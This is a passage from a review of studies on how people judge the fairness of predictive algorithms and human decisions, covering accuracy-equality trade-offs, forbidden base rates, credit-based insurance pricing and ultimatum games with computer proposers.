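In both medicine and criminal justice, respondents gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality when the stakes were high. In the medical scenarios, some respondents read that the algorithm would predict skin cancer and others that it would predict how severe a case of flu would become. For criminal justice, the researchers compared predictions used to set prison time with predictions used to set bail.

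But in this table, the equal algorithm is less accurate for women than either of the others, and far less accurate for men. A respondent who cared only about women would choose the algorithm in between, and would prefer even the most accurate one to the equal one. So people who reject the equal algorithm may still care about the gap between men and women, but not want to make predictions worse for everybody, especially when a mistake could kill someone. The criminal justice comparison also changed the outcome being predicted as well as the stakes, because the prison question was about future crimes and the bail question was about turning up in court.

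### Does the reason for a gap matter?

People may also accept a gap if they think there is a good reason for it. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied this by asking about a hospital that uses a model to detect cancer in patients of two races, called Race A and Race B. Each question gave some information about the accuracy of models trained on only one race and the amount of training data for each race. In one example, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and there was three times as much data for Race A. Respondents then rated three candidates for the final model from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair).

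| Final model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Gap preserved | 88% | 78% |

Every respondent answered 28 questions, which combined seven versions of the separate accuracies with four versions of the data. When the separate models were equally accurate, respondents considered both of the equal candidates fairer than the one with a gap. When respondents had no information about the separate models, they preferred the candidate with equal accuracy at the higher level to the other two. But when the separate models differed by ten points, they rated the candidate that preserved the gap highest on average. It made little difference whether the accuracies were 95% and 85% or 75% and 65%.

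This result is strange if people simply want accuracy. A model with 88% accuracy for both races would help Race B without hurting Race A, yet on average respondents rated it below a model that left Race B ten points behind. Tong and colleagues suggest that respondents treated the accuracies of the separate models as a reference point and judged each candidate by how far it departed from them. Respondents with some technical knowledge may also have doubted that a joint model could reach 88% for Race B when a model built only for that race reached 78%. The researchers did not test either explanation.

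The statistical evidence for this preference is also rather weak. Preserving the gap scored significantly higher than equality at the average, but in three of the four versions with a gap, its lead over equality at the higher level reached only $p < 0.1$, short of the usual $p < 0.05$ threshold. The more reliable finding is that respondents disliked equalising accuracy at the average, which takes accuracy away from one race.

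The amount of training data changed how respondents interpreted the gap. When Race A had three or twenty times as much data and the more accurate model, preserving the gap still had the highest average rating, but its lead was not significant. When Race A had more data but the less accurate model, the lead was significant in three of four comparisons. Respondents may plausibly have seen a shortage of data as a problem the hospital could fix. When a race did worse despite having more data, they may have inferred that its cases were harder to diagnose and blamed the model less. Tong and colleagues favour this interpretation, but they compared which results were significant in each condition and did not report a direct test of the difference between conditions.

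The researchers present the study as a test of infra-marginality, which arises when groups have different base rates, but respondents never saw a base rate. The researchers thought base rates would confuse people, because a model that always predicts "no cancer" is highly accurate for a group in which cancer is rare. They used the accuracies of separate models instead. The results are therefore evidence about whether people accept a gap that may reflect harder cases, but only indirect evidence about whether they would accept the racial gap in COMPAS false positive rates.

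The sample was also unusual. Between 30 November 2023 and 10 January 2024, the researchers recruited people through mailing lists in a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded others for answering too quickly, inconsistently or almost identically throughout. That left 85 people, 52 of whom rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 5 or higher out of 7. People with that background know that a model learns better from more data, and other members of the public might not infer the same thing from a shortage of data.

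### Dividing a loan between two people

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge loan decisions that required no prediction. They told Mechanical Turk workers that a loan officer had $50,000 to divide between two applicants, and gave each applicant's repayment rate. Respondents rated three decisions: giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting the money equally, and splitting it in proportion to the two rates. Saxena and colleagues call the proportional split "calibrated fairness", meaning that people receive money in proportion to merit, here their repayment rate. The term is unrelated to the calibration of risk scores across groups.

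In an initial study with 200 people, each respondent saw one of four pairs of applicants.

| Repayment rates | Proportional split | What respondents considered fairer |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | Either split over giving everything to one person |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | Proportional split over both alternatives |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | Proportional split, or everything to one person, over an equal split |
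| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | Proportional split over an equal split |

Respondents therefore rejected equal outcomes once the applicants' repayment rates clearly differed, which seems to contradict the result for demographic parity. The results probably differ because the loan question gave the relevant difference between people as a single number, whereas respondents in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues had to combine ten outcomes with twenty predictions to see whether an inequality had any justification. Respondents in the loan study also did not want the strongest applicant to get all the money unless the difference was very large. A bank cannot always split the money, and a court deciding whether to jail someone has nothing to divide.

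Saxena and colleagues then asked 1,800 people about dividing loan money between a black man and a white man, and another 1,800 about dividing it between a white woman and a white man. When the repayment rates were 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%, and the better applicant was black, respondents considered it fairer to give him everything than to split the money equally. They did not when the better applicant was white. Similarly, they preferred giving everything to the better applicant if that was the woman, but not if it was the man. The researchers interpret this as support for affirmative action. Whatever the applicants' race or gender, respondents also considered it fairer to split the money in proportion to repayment rates than to split it equally, for every pair of rates except 55% and 50%. They therefore based their judgments mainly on repayment and adjusted them for group membership.

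Other groups have judged the same scenario with a computer system making the decision. In *I agree with the decision, but they didn't deserve this*, 99 students in fields close to algorithm development also found the proportional split fairest. But in *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kleanthous and Kasinidou, 2025), 150 law students and young lawyers found the equal split most just and giving everything to one person least just.

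Legal training might explain the difference, or nationality, since 66 of the 150 respondents came from South Africa. The wording might also explain it. The proportional case included a repayment rate of 70% for one applicant, while the description of the equal split included no rates, and respondents who commented on it often asked for missing details such as these. If people don't know how far two applicants differ, an equal split is a natural choice. Respondents also read that the system considered race and gender, and many objected to that.

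### Ignoring group membership, or favouring a group

Many people would rather a model ignored race and gender than balanced its results across groups. Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024) tested this idea in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution. They recruited 575 Americans in full-time work and analysed the answers of 557. Participants imagined finding a suitable job at a company that screened applicants with algorithms, and read a notice promising accuracy, efficiency and fair recruitment. One group read only that. The other groups were also told either that the algorithms ignored characteristics such as race and gender, that black and white applicants had similar chances of an interview, or that *qualified* black and white applicants did.

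On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating of procedural fairness was 3.57 for the algorithm that ignored demographics and 3.35 for the unspecified one, a modest difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect appeared among women and non-binary respondents but was not significant among men.

The parity and equal opportunity notices did not raise fairness ratings, which averaged 3.31 and 3.39. This is weak evidence about what people think of those criteria, because readers may not have understood the notices. In a check of whether they understood that the algorithm ensured equal outcomes or equal opportunities, people who had read the relevant notice scored no higher than people who had read the unspecified one. The paper also reports that the equal opportunity notice made the algorithm seem less fair than the unspecified notice did, but the average rating was slightly higher for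 the equal opportunity notice. The regression compared each notice with the average of all four, which the popular "blind" notice pulled up, and not with the unspecified notice.

Respondents may also overestimate what blindness guarantees. Morse and colleagues point out that other data can carry the same information as race or gender, so a model can reproduce group differences without using either. A company could truthfully publish the most popular notice and still invite far fewer black applicants to interviews.

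*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) compared even-handed treatment with deliberate favouritism. In two experiments, 598 Americans read about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interviews, and 595 read about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Some read that the algorithm was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group. Others read that, among similar people, it was more likely to recommend members of historically marginalised groups, and others that it was more likely to recommend members of historically favoured ones. The rest, for comparison, read nothing about how it treated different groups.

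In both experiments, respondents judged the even-handed algorithm fairest, ahead of the one with no description. For hiring, they considered it fairer to favour marginalised groups than privileged ones, but for bail they disapproved of both about equally. One possible reason is that applicants compete for a job, so an advantage for one group can offset an earlier disadvantage, whereas releasing one defendant does not help another.

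These averages hide disagreement about algorithms that help marginalised groups. In hiring, more liberal respondents trusted and supported such algorithms more. For bail, race mattered more than politics, and respondents who were not white considered the algorithm fairer than white respondents did. Lima and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to different beliefs about who is marginalised. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people, and in the bail experiment white respondents were less likely to name racial minorities. Telling respondents about past injustice made no difference.

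Respondents did agree on even-handed treatment, but the researchers asked about a case that avoids the hardest problem. Their even-handed algorithm treats people with similar qualifications or criminal records alike. Such an algorithm could still recommend 40% of one group and 16% of another, but respondents saw no figures showing a result like this. They also weren't told whether favouring a group would make the algorithm less accurate.

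### Why the answers differ

*Utility on the Brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Zurich with 109 science and technology students. The students saw how many black and white job seekers a model had classified correctly and incorrectly when allocating places in a job-coaching programme, and then chose one of four ratios to compare across the groups. Of the 54 students given no further guidance, 19 chose accuracy, 17 chose equal opportunity (among people able to find work, the share who got a place), and 14 chose demographic parity. Only 4 chose the share of all job seekers who got a place and then found work.

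The other 55 students first considered who benefits from coaching and whether people who would not find a job anyway deserve a place. Of these, 31 ended up with equal opportunity and only 6 with accuracy. Some of this shift came from the structure of the questions, because half of the possible answer combinations led to equal opportunity. Still, more people will support equal opportunity when they are asked who deserves help than when they are given a list of four ratios.

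Each student then calculated the chosen ratio for both races and rated how fair the allocation was. All the students judged the same decisions, but those decisions looked very different depending on the ratio.

| Ratio compared | White | Black | Average fairness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 72% | 4.2 |
| Equal opportunity | about 95% | about 87% | 3.4 |
| Demographic parity | 88% | 67% | 3.0 |
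| Got a place and found work | 69% | 46% | 2.5 |

The equal opportunity percentages here follow from the other three rows. The paper gives 78% and 69%, but these appear to be predictive values, the shares of people *in the programme* who found work. The gap is similar either way. Students who had calculated a larger gap gave lower ratings, and the researchers conclude that the size of the gap matters more than the choice of criterion. The evidence for this is limited because each criterion had a fixed gap and students chose the criterion themselves. Those who cared about demographic parity may already have been inclined to give lower ratings.

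The same effect probably influenced the results of the other experiments. Srivastava and colleagues showed people individual predictions and asked which algorithm was "discriminatory", a word that directs attention to groups, and people counted who was flagged. Tong and colleagues showed only accuracies, so their respondents could not choose demographic parity. Morse's and Lima's teams described a policy in words, and a promise to treat everyone alike sounds good when people see no figures for its effects.

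People seem to favor equal outcomes less when they have information about merit or causes. They accepted unequal loans when they knew the repayment rates, and unequal accuracy when they saw evidence from separate models that one group's cases were harder. Kandul and colleagues also cite a hiring experiment by Sengewald and co-authors, in which people thought it was fairer for a system to give qualified candidates from each group equal chances than to aim for demographic parity. High stakes also reduce support for equal outcomes, at least when equality would mean more mistakes for everyone.

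Hardly any of these experiments tested what people would give up for equality. The exceptions are the short survey with three algorithms and the averaged candidate in the cancer study, and in the cancer study respondents preferred to keep the gap. Nobody has yet given a large, representative sample a choice like the one over COMPAS, showing the base rates, the error rates for each group and the loss in overall accuracy together.

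Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate fairness criterion is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given setting. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this assumes people are good judges of what is actually fair. Saxena and colleagues avoid the assumption by stating that they describe public attitudes and do not endorse them. Even a developer willing to follow public opinion would have trouble doing so, because a survey that shows predictions without accuracy differences would point to demographic parity, and one that explains why accuracy differs could point to leaving the accuracy gap alone.

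## Which accurate inferences do people still call unfair?

People's beliefs about accuracy predict most of their judgments about whether using a single feature is fair, but not all of them. When Grgić-Hlača's team asked Americans to suppose that race made predictions of reoffending more accurate, most still would not call its use fair. Several rules could explain this. People may want to understand why information predicts the outcome. They may object to penalising people for things they cannot control, or to any use of traits protected by discrimination law, such as race and sex. They may also object when an accurate prediction harms people who are already badly off. The earliest evidence on these explanations concerns human decision-makers.

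### Forbidden base rates

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) introduced the term "forbidden base rate" for a statistic that a good statistician would readily use but that deeply offends a religious or political community. They argue that people treat some values, such as racial equality, as sacred and refuse to weigh them against money or accuracy.

In one experiment, 199 undergraduates read about an insurance executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Fires or break-ins damaged 10% of houses each year in three of the towns and less than 1% in the other three. Some students read nothing about race, while others read that the high-risk towns were 85% black and the low-risk towns 85% white. In a version the researchers added later, the high-risk towns were 85% white.

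The researchers used a questionnaire about race relations to divide the students into racial liberals, moderates and conservatives. When the high-risk towns were mostly black, liberals rated their agreement that the executive should charge the same price everywhere at an average of 6.6 out of 9. The average for every other combination of political group and type of town was about 5 or less. Liberals were also the angriest at an executive who refused to insure the mostly black towns, although the difference between them and the next angriest group was only borderline significant. Conservatives answered similarly whether the high-risk towns were black or white.

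The liberals were no more likely than other students to deny that the towns differed in risk, or to argue that equal prices would earn the company more in the long run. But they more often said that the company should not use the statistics even if they were true. This is a very clear case of people calling an accurate inference unfair, but the comparison involved only about 40 students. The instructions also warned everybody that they would probably have to explain their answers, which may have encouraged them to give answers that sounded respectable.

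In a second experiment, 330 participants acted as the insurer and set a fire insurance premium for a homeowner in a high-risk part of Columbus, Ohio. To make a fair profit, the company needed to charge $1,000 there and $100 in the safest area, or $430 if it charged the same price everywhere. After naming a price, some participants learned that 70% of people in the high-risk area were black, compared with 10% in the safest one. Of the liberals who learned this, 27 of 52 lowered their price, as did 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. The average cut across all liberals was $190. Eleven participants, nine of them conservatives, raised their price. Liberals who learned the area's racial makeup also expressed more interest in attending a rally for racial equality or an African American art show than liberals who had learned nothing about race.

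Neither experiment used race to set prices. Prices depended on how often houses were damaged, and many liberals objected only when they learned who lived in them. A rule against using protected traits can explain these objections only if it also covers statistics that correlate with those traits. The version with white high-risk towns suggests that it matters who pays. However, participants may have wanted to protect black homeowners because of past discrimination or because they assumed these homeowners were poorer, and the experiments do not separate these reasons.

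### Criticising an inference and making it

People who reject a base rate may still use it. Suppose a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and you learn that one of them has performed surgery. Nurses perform some minor surgery, such as removing skin cancers, so this is strong evidence that the person is the doctor, but not proof. Bayes' rule combines the evidence with the odds before it arrived:

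$$\frac{\Pr(\text{doctor} \mid \text{surgery})}{\Pr(\text{nurse} \mid \text{surgery})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{surgery} \mid \text{doctor})}{\Pr(\text{surgery} \mid \text{nurse})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{doctor})}{\Pr(\text{nurse})}$$

Suppose the man is the doctor in 70% of such pairs, and doctors are three times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. If the man performed it, the odds that he is the doctor are $3 \times 70/30$, or 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%. If the woman performed it, the odds that she is the doctor are $3 \times 30/70$, or about 1.3 to 1, a probability of 56%.

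*People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2018) found that people condemn this inference when somebody else makes it. In the first study, 199 Mechanical Turk workers read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors. They then rated a stranger's statement that the man was more likely to be one, giving it an average of 2.1 for fairness and 2.3 for accuracy on 7-point scales. In a later study, participants who could share 30 cents with a stranger gave an average of 4 cents to one who had made this inference and 10 cents to one who had called the two equally likely.

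When the researchers asked for probabilities, though, people made the inference themselves. Each participant learned that either the man or the woman had performed surgery, then estimated the chance that this person was the doctor, so nobody had to compare the two given the same evidence. The average estimate was 86% for the man and 78% for the woman.

In the last study, the same 348 people did both tasks. They first estimated the chance that someone who had talked to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot, averaging 90% for a man and 68% for a woman. They then rated the stranger's remark about doctors at 3.3 on average, below the neutral midpoint of 4. Even among the stranger's harshest critics, the estimate was about ten points higher for the man than for the woman.

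One explanation is hypocrisy. Another, offered by Cao and colleagues, is that participants thought a stranger who made such a remark was more likely to be sexist than to be reasoning from statistics. If so, they were condemning the speaker's presumed motives, which they had themselves inferred from a base rate. They also rated the remark as inaccurate, whereas Tetlock's liberals had accepted the statistics. The study is therefore better evidence that people fail to recognise some accurate inferences than that they reject inferences they know to be accurate.

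The condemnation was also selective. When the job was butcher, firefighter or construction worker, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to have it, and they rated the stranger close to neutral. Butchers have about the same gender balance as doctors, so the base rate alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people care more about gender equality in high-status professions, but they did not test this. If people objected to every inference from a protected trait, we would not expect this pattern.

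### Credit scores in car insurance

People object to some accurate predictions even in insurance, where the industry already treats accurate prediction as fair. Under the principle of *actuarial fairness*, customers should pay according to what the insurer expects them to cost, whatever the reason. Kiviat (2019), in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, studied what happened after American car insurers began using credit scores in the early 1990s. She analysed more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from regulatory and legislative debates. Regulators at first doubted that credit scores predicted insurance claims. Within a few years most accepted that the scores were predictive, but objections to their use continued.

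Regulators and legislators wanted to know why the scores worked. Insurers replied that this was irrelevant. One actuary pointed out that past accidents do not cause future accidents either, so requiring causes would rule out every factor insurers use. That is a good argument against requiring proof of causation, but most of the lawmakers wanted only a plausible explanation that would let them judge whether people with low scores deserved to pay more.

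Insurers suggested that credit scores predict claims because irresponsible people both miss loan payments and drive carelessly. Some regulators suggested that the cause was low income. Claims are not the same as accidents, and a driver on the minimum wage may have to claim for a few hundred dollars' damage that a richer driver would pay for without claiming. The prediction is equally accurate under either explanation. Lawmakers were generally willing to let insurers charge people more for being irresponsible, but many were unwilling to let them charge people more for being poor.

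They also asked how people came to have low scores. One Michigan legislator cited grandparents who had paid cash for everything, and called it absurd that they should pay more because they had little credit history. A model law, which 29 states adopted at least in part, listed events for which insurers should make exceptions, including serious illness, job loss, divorce and military deployment overseas. These are closer to things people should not be blamed for than things they cannot control, since divorce and enlistment are usually choices.

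Effects on whole groups had less influence. A federal report in 2007 found that more than a quarter of African Americans in its sample had insurance scores in the lowest tenth and only 3% in the highest. The legislators who wrote the model law discussed the higher prices for minorities and people with low incomes but decided not to address them. All of this evidence comes from public debate, where politicians may give the reasons that sound best.

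### Which data may set a price?

Members of the public make similar distinctions. *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021) reports a survey in which a nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults rated how fair it is for car insurers and lenders to use various kinds of data, 16 for each industry. Respondents were told that, according to the company's statistical analysis, every kind helped to predict insurance claims or unpaid loans.

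Many respondents still objected to some of these uses. While 75% thought it fair for a car insurer to use speeding tickets, only 33% thought it fair for a lender to do so. The pattern reversed for credit reports or scores, which 68% thought fair for lenders to use and 36% thought fair for car insurers. Roughly three-quarters considered it unfair for a car insurer to use grocery purchases. Some respondents did not believe the data predicted anything, so perceived accuracy accounts for part of these differences.

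Respondents who thought a use was fair mostly said that the data were related to the outcome. A few mentioned the statistics, but far more described a connection that made sense to them. They said, for example, that somebody who pays other bills on time will probably repay a loan, or that somebody who is responsible with credit will drive responsibly.

Those who thought a use was unfair most often complained that it grouped people who had done nothing wrong with people who had. Half of respondents accepted a device that records how sharply a driver brakes and turns, but only about 30% accepted one that records the time of day. One respondent said a person out at night might "have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer". Changing address had the same problem, since people move for a better job as well as because of eviction.

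In these answers, some respondents mentioned people's lack of control, saying for example that medical bills can ruin a credit score. But respondents did not necessarily accept the use of information about deliberate behaviour. Web browsing, social media activity and grocery purchases came near the bottom of both lists, alongside race and sex.

Of the candidate rules, Kiviat's two studies most consistently support a visible causal link, provided that the link also reflects on the person in a way that seems to justify the price. This support is indirect, because respondents explained their ratings after giving them, and people can invent reasons for a gut reaction. A direct test would describe the same correlation to all respondents, tell half that carelessness explains it and the other half that poverty does, and compare the ratings.

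### Control and relevance in a hiring experiment

Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, tried to separate a feature's relevance from people's control over it. They told Mechanical Turk workers that an algorithm would choose people to label photographs of dogs by breed. In a pilot survey, 50 people had rated eyesight and age as relevant to this task but largely beyond a person's control, and parents' income and occupation as neither relevant nor controllable. The researchers then described three algorithms, with either small or large differences in accuracy.

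| Algorithm | Information used | Accuracy (small differences) | Accuracy (large differences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance on a labelling test | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| 2 | The same, plus eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| 3 | The same as 2, plus parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Of the participants, 114 acted as managers, and each recommended one of two algorithms. They preferred the more accurate one. They considered algorithm 3 fairer than algorithms 1 and 2, but their fairness judgments did not clearly differ between those two.

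Another 1,404 people applied for the work, labelled ten photographs and then learned that an algorithm had hired or rejected them. The researchers had in fact invented the algorithms and hired people at random. Those who got the job hardly cared which algorithm had chosen them. Rejected applicants who had seen the accuracy figures were more satisfied with algorithms 2 and 3 than with algorithm 1 and thought the decisions of those two were better justified, but the difference in fairness ratings was not significant. So adding information that people cannot control did not make rejection harder to accept, and if anything the higher accuracy made it easier.

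Every applicant also received a dollar and could share it with the person who had supposedly picked the algorithm. This gave the researchers a measure of resentment that did not depend on what applicants said. When applicants saw no accuracy figures, fewer of the rejected ones shared anything under algorithm 3 than under the other two. When they saw the figures, more shared under algorithm 3 than under algorithm 1. But when the differences in accuracy were large, more people still shared under algorithm 2 than under algorithm 3, even though algorithm 2 was 13 points less accurate. Evidence of accuracy seems to only partly make up for the missing connection between parents' income and dog breeds.

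The rule about control fits these results poorly. In the pilot, fairness ratings closely followed perceived relevance and had no relation to perceived control, and in the earlier bail survey by Grgić-Hlača's team, control had only a small effect. The exception was applicants with poor eyesight, who rated the process about one point lower out of five than everyone else did on fairness, justification and satisfaction. Applicants with low-income parents were not significantly more negative than average. Perhaps people mind lacking control over a feature mainly when it puts *them* at a disadvantage and the reason is obvious, but that is a guess based on one feature.

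Estornell and colleagues warn against concluding that people do not care about control. The job in their study paid 50 cents, and they deliberately left out race and gender. They also could not test whether control makes up for a lack of relevance, because none of their algorithms used information that was controllable but irrelevant.

### Protected traits and people who are already badly off

The blogger Jeff Kaufman proposes a different explanation in *Prediction and Fairness* (2014). Bad outcomes tend to cluster, so accurate predictions often burden people who already have other disadvantages. People with low incomes are less likely to repay a large loan, and cars in poor neighbourhoods are more likely to be vandalised. Kaufman thinks people mind much less when the burden falls on a more advantaged group. Car insurers charge men more because men have more accidents, and Kaufman expects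 most people would also accept higher health insurance premiums for the rich if the rich cost more to insure. He expects more objections if the roles were reversed, but offers no data.

He also gives readers a way to examine their own motives. Suppose you oppose drug tests for job applicants as an affront to dignity, because you assume they keep people who badly need work from getting it. You then learn of research finding that employers who cannot test guess badly at drug use from applicants' apparent race, and that they hire more black applicants once they can test. If this makes you more willing to accept the tests, your objection was at least partly about who the tests would harm.

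Tetlock's study of black and white towns supports the asymmetry among liberals but not among conservatives. The experiments by Lima's team also suggest it for hiring but not for bail, though they tested deliberate favouritism rather than the side effects of accurate prediction.

Kaufman's example of men and car insurance fits less well with Kiviat's survey, in which sex was among the least acceptable things for a car insurer to use. The survey did not specify which sex would pay more, so some respondents may have imagined women would. The result still suggests that some people object to pricing by a protected trait whoever pays more. Together with the liberals' objection to fire statistics and the mild reaction to inferences about butchers, it suggests that protected status is one reason people object, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for an objection.

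Being badly off is also different from having been wronged. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes an objection to *compounding injustice*, which is harming people again by acting on a risk that past mistreatment created. This objection can be a reason to accept less accurate predictions. It would protect a family whose low credit score results from discrimination in lending, but not necessarily one that is poor through bad luck. Kaufman's concern about inequality covers both families. Black towns in an American insurance scenario bring to mind both inequality and past injustice, so we can't tell from Tetlock's results which of the two people were responding to.

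Protecting people who are badly off usually makes somebody else pay. In *Pricing Protection*, Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that after Washington State banned the use of credit scores in pricing home insurance, homeowners with low scores paid about $175 less per year and those with high scores about $100 more. Voters may be less sympathetic once they notice this. Kiviat recounts that before a 2006 ballot in Oregon, polls suggested that a ban on credit-based pricing would pass. Insurers turned opinion around with a $5 million campaign arguing that people with good credit should not have to subsidise people with bad credit. Kaufman would prefer to let companies predict freely and redistribute money through taxes, though he does not think that removing the restrictions on prediction without the redistribution would be an improvement.

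A proper test of the asymmetry would keep the prediction and its accuracy the same and vary only whether rich or poor people pay more. The closest evidence here is Tetlock's comparison between black and white towns, but it varied race instead of income and included only about 40 liberals. The data therefore support an asymmetry among American racial liberals when the people who pay more are black. Extending it to poor people in general, or to people with other politics, is conjecture.

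## Does giving the decision to a computer remove the complaint of bias?

People who condemn a stranger for guessing that the man is the doctor may object mainly to the sexism they presume is behind the guess. If so, they may not object when a computer makes the same guess, because a computer has no opinion of women.

### The delegation argument

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

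1. People can object to a decision because it was mistaken or because it was unfair, and it was unfair only if the decider was prejudiced, had favourites or treated similar people differently.
2. A computer has no prejudices or favourites, and it applies the same rule to everyone.
3. So people can object to a computer's decision only if it was mistaken.
4. The computer's inferences are accurate.
5. So nobody has anything to object to.

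Giving the decision to an accurate model removes the complaint only if the model is right about the person complaining. A model that is 88% accurate is still wrong about 12 people in every 100, and those 12 can complain of a mistake.

Members of the public come closest to making the whole argument. The interviewees who told researchers that algorithms are impartial by definition and differ only in accuracy made most of it. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) quotes a respondent who wanted a computer to assess job applications because it "would not be swayed by my gender or appearance". Two of Leventhal's six rules of fair procedure, consistency and the suppression of bias, also lend some support to the first step, but the argument leaves out most of the other four.

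### A more careful version

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, agree that an algorithm has no built-in preference for discrimination and "no ulterior motives". But they conclude only that, if people choose the right objective and the right data, an algorithm removes the bias that enters when a person decides without a fixed procedure. They call it naive, and even dangerous, to treat "algorithmic" as a synonym for "objective".

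Kleinberg and colleagues' main claim is that an algorithm leaves more evidence to examine than human managers do. When a company hires few women, a court has to work out why, and the managers may lie about their reasons or not know them. With an algorithm, Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between two programs that people often confuse. The *trainer* takes past data and an objective, such as predicting which salespeople will bring in the most revenue, and produces the *screener*, which scores applicants. An investigator can't tell what the screener will do by reading its code, but can run it, change one fact about an applicant and see whether the score changes. The investigator can also check which data and objective the developers gave the trainer.

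This makes it possible to trace a gap in hiring to its source. The gap may come from the screener's direct use of gender, from an objective or available information that puts women at a disadvantage, or from poor predictions. It may also come from differences that existed before anyone applied, such as unequal schooling.

In one of their examples, a college uses letters of recommendation from teachers, some of whom are racially biased. An algorithm that uses each student's race can detect that students from one group get better college grades than their letters would suggest, and adjust its predictions. The "blind" algorithm that respondents liked best in the experiment by Morse's team can't make this adjustment because it doesn't use race, so it could carry the teachers' bias into admissions.

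All of this depends on regulation that requires companies to store the training data and every other component, and to let outsiders examine and experiment with them. Without such safeguards, Kleinberg and colleagues warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Their case for algorithms is nearly the reverse of the delegation argument, because they think a good reason to use an algorithm is that people who suspect discrimination can find out whether they are right, which makes a justified complaint easier to prove.

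### Unfair offers from a computer

Whether or not the argument is sound, it might still describe how people react. Economists and psychologists use the *ultimatum game* to test whether people mind unequal treatment less when no person chose it. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders often turn down low offers.

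In *When social outcomes aren't fair*, Blount (1995) compared offers from a person who would keep the rest of the money with offers a computer drew at random. People were willing to accept less from the random draw. This is the classic evidence that resentment depends on who caused an outcome as well as on the outcome.

Later experiments only partly support this. In *Money talks*, a 2014 study with 28 participants, responders rejected 34% of offers from people and 18% of offers from computers. In *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* (2012), 51 participants also rejected more unfair offers from people than from computers. But one of the two statistical analyses showed no sign that the difference was specific to unfair offers, so some participants may have been more willing to reject any offer from a person.

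Two other experiments found hardly any difference between offers chosen by people and by computers. *There's Something about a Fair Split* (2012) looked at offers that gave the responder 2 units out of 10. Responders rejected 33.2% of them when the proposer had chosen the offer and 30.5% when the computer had. The alternative to the offer mattered far more. Responders rejected 47.3% of these offers when the proposer could have split the money equally, but 18.6% when the only alternative was even worse for them. In a three-person version, *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013), responders accepted 52% of offers from people and 53% of offers from computers.

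In recent games, algorithms choose their offers instead of drawing them at random, which is closer to what a bank's model does. In *Ultimatum Bargaining* (2024), Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues tested an algorithm that imitated people, one that maximised its own gains and one that came with no explanation. Participants generally treated all three like a human opponent, but they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

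In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had participants bargain over 100 points with a person or with an AI agent built on a GPT model. The players took turns making offers for up to three stages, and the points lost value with each delay. Responders were about equally willing to accept unfair offers from a person and from an AI agent that earned nothing for anyone. They were more willing to accept them when the agent's earnings could go to another participant.

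Some results point in the opposite direction. Fu and colleagues cite a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and co-authors (2025) in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from AI more often than similar offers from people. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that British and American respondents considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a person. By contrast, TechRound, a technology news site, reports an experiment at University College Dublin in which people who could take $0.10 or leave with nothing were more willing to accept a bad deal from a machine. The researchers think people see AI as guided by reason and humans by emotion.

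Even a consistent result would be hard to interpret, because rejecting an offer punishes a human proposer but not a computer. A responder may accept a computer's low offer while thinking it just as unfair, because rejecting it would only lose them money. When the computer earns money for a person, rejection hurts somebody who didn't make the offer, which could explain why responders in the experiment by Fu's team accepted more. These games also differ greatly from lending or hiring, because the computer infers nothing about the responder, so nobody can feel insulted at being classed as a bad risk.

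### Why a computer's disparities look less biased

Experiments about hiring and lending test the argument more directly. Claudy and colleagues asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager decided and one where an AI program did. On a scale from −10 (the manager is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), the average answer was 4.2. Yet about 77% wanted the manager to decide their own case. They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job. One participant wrote that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm."

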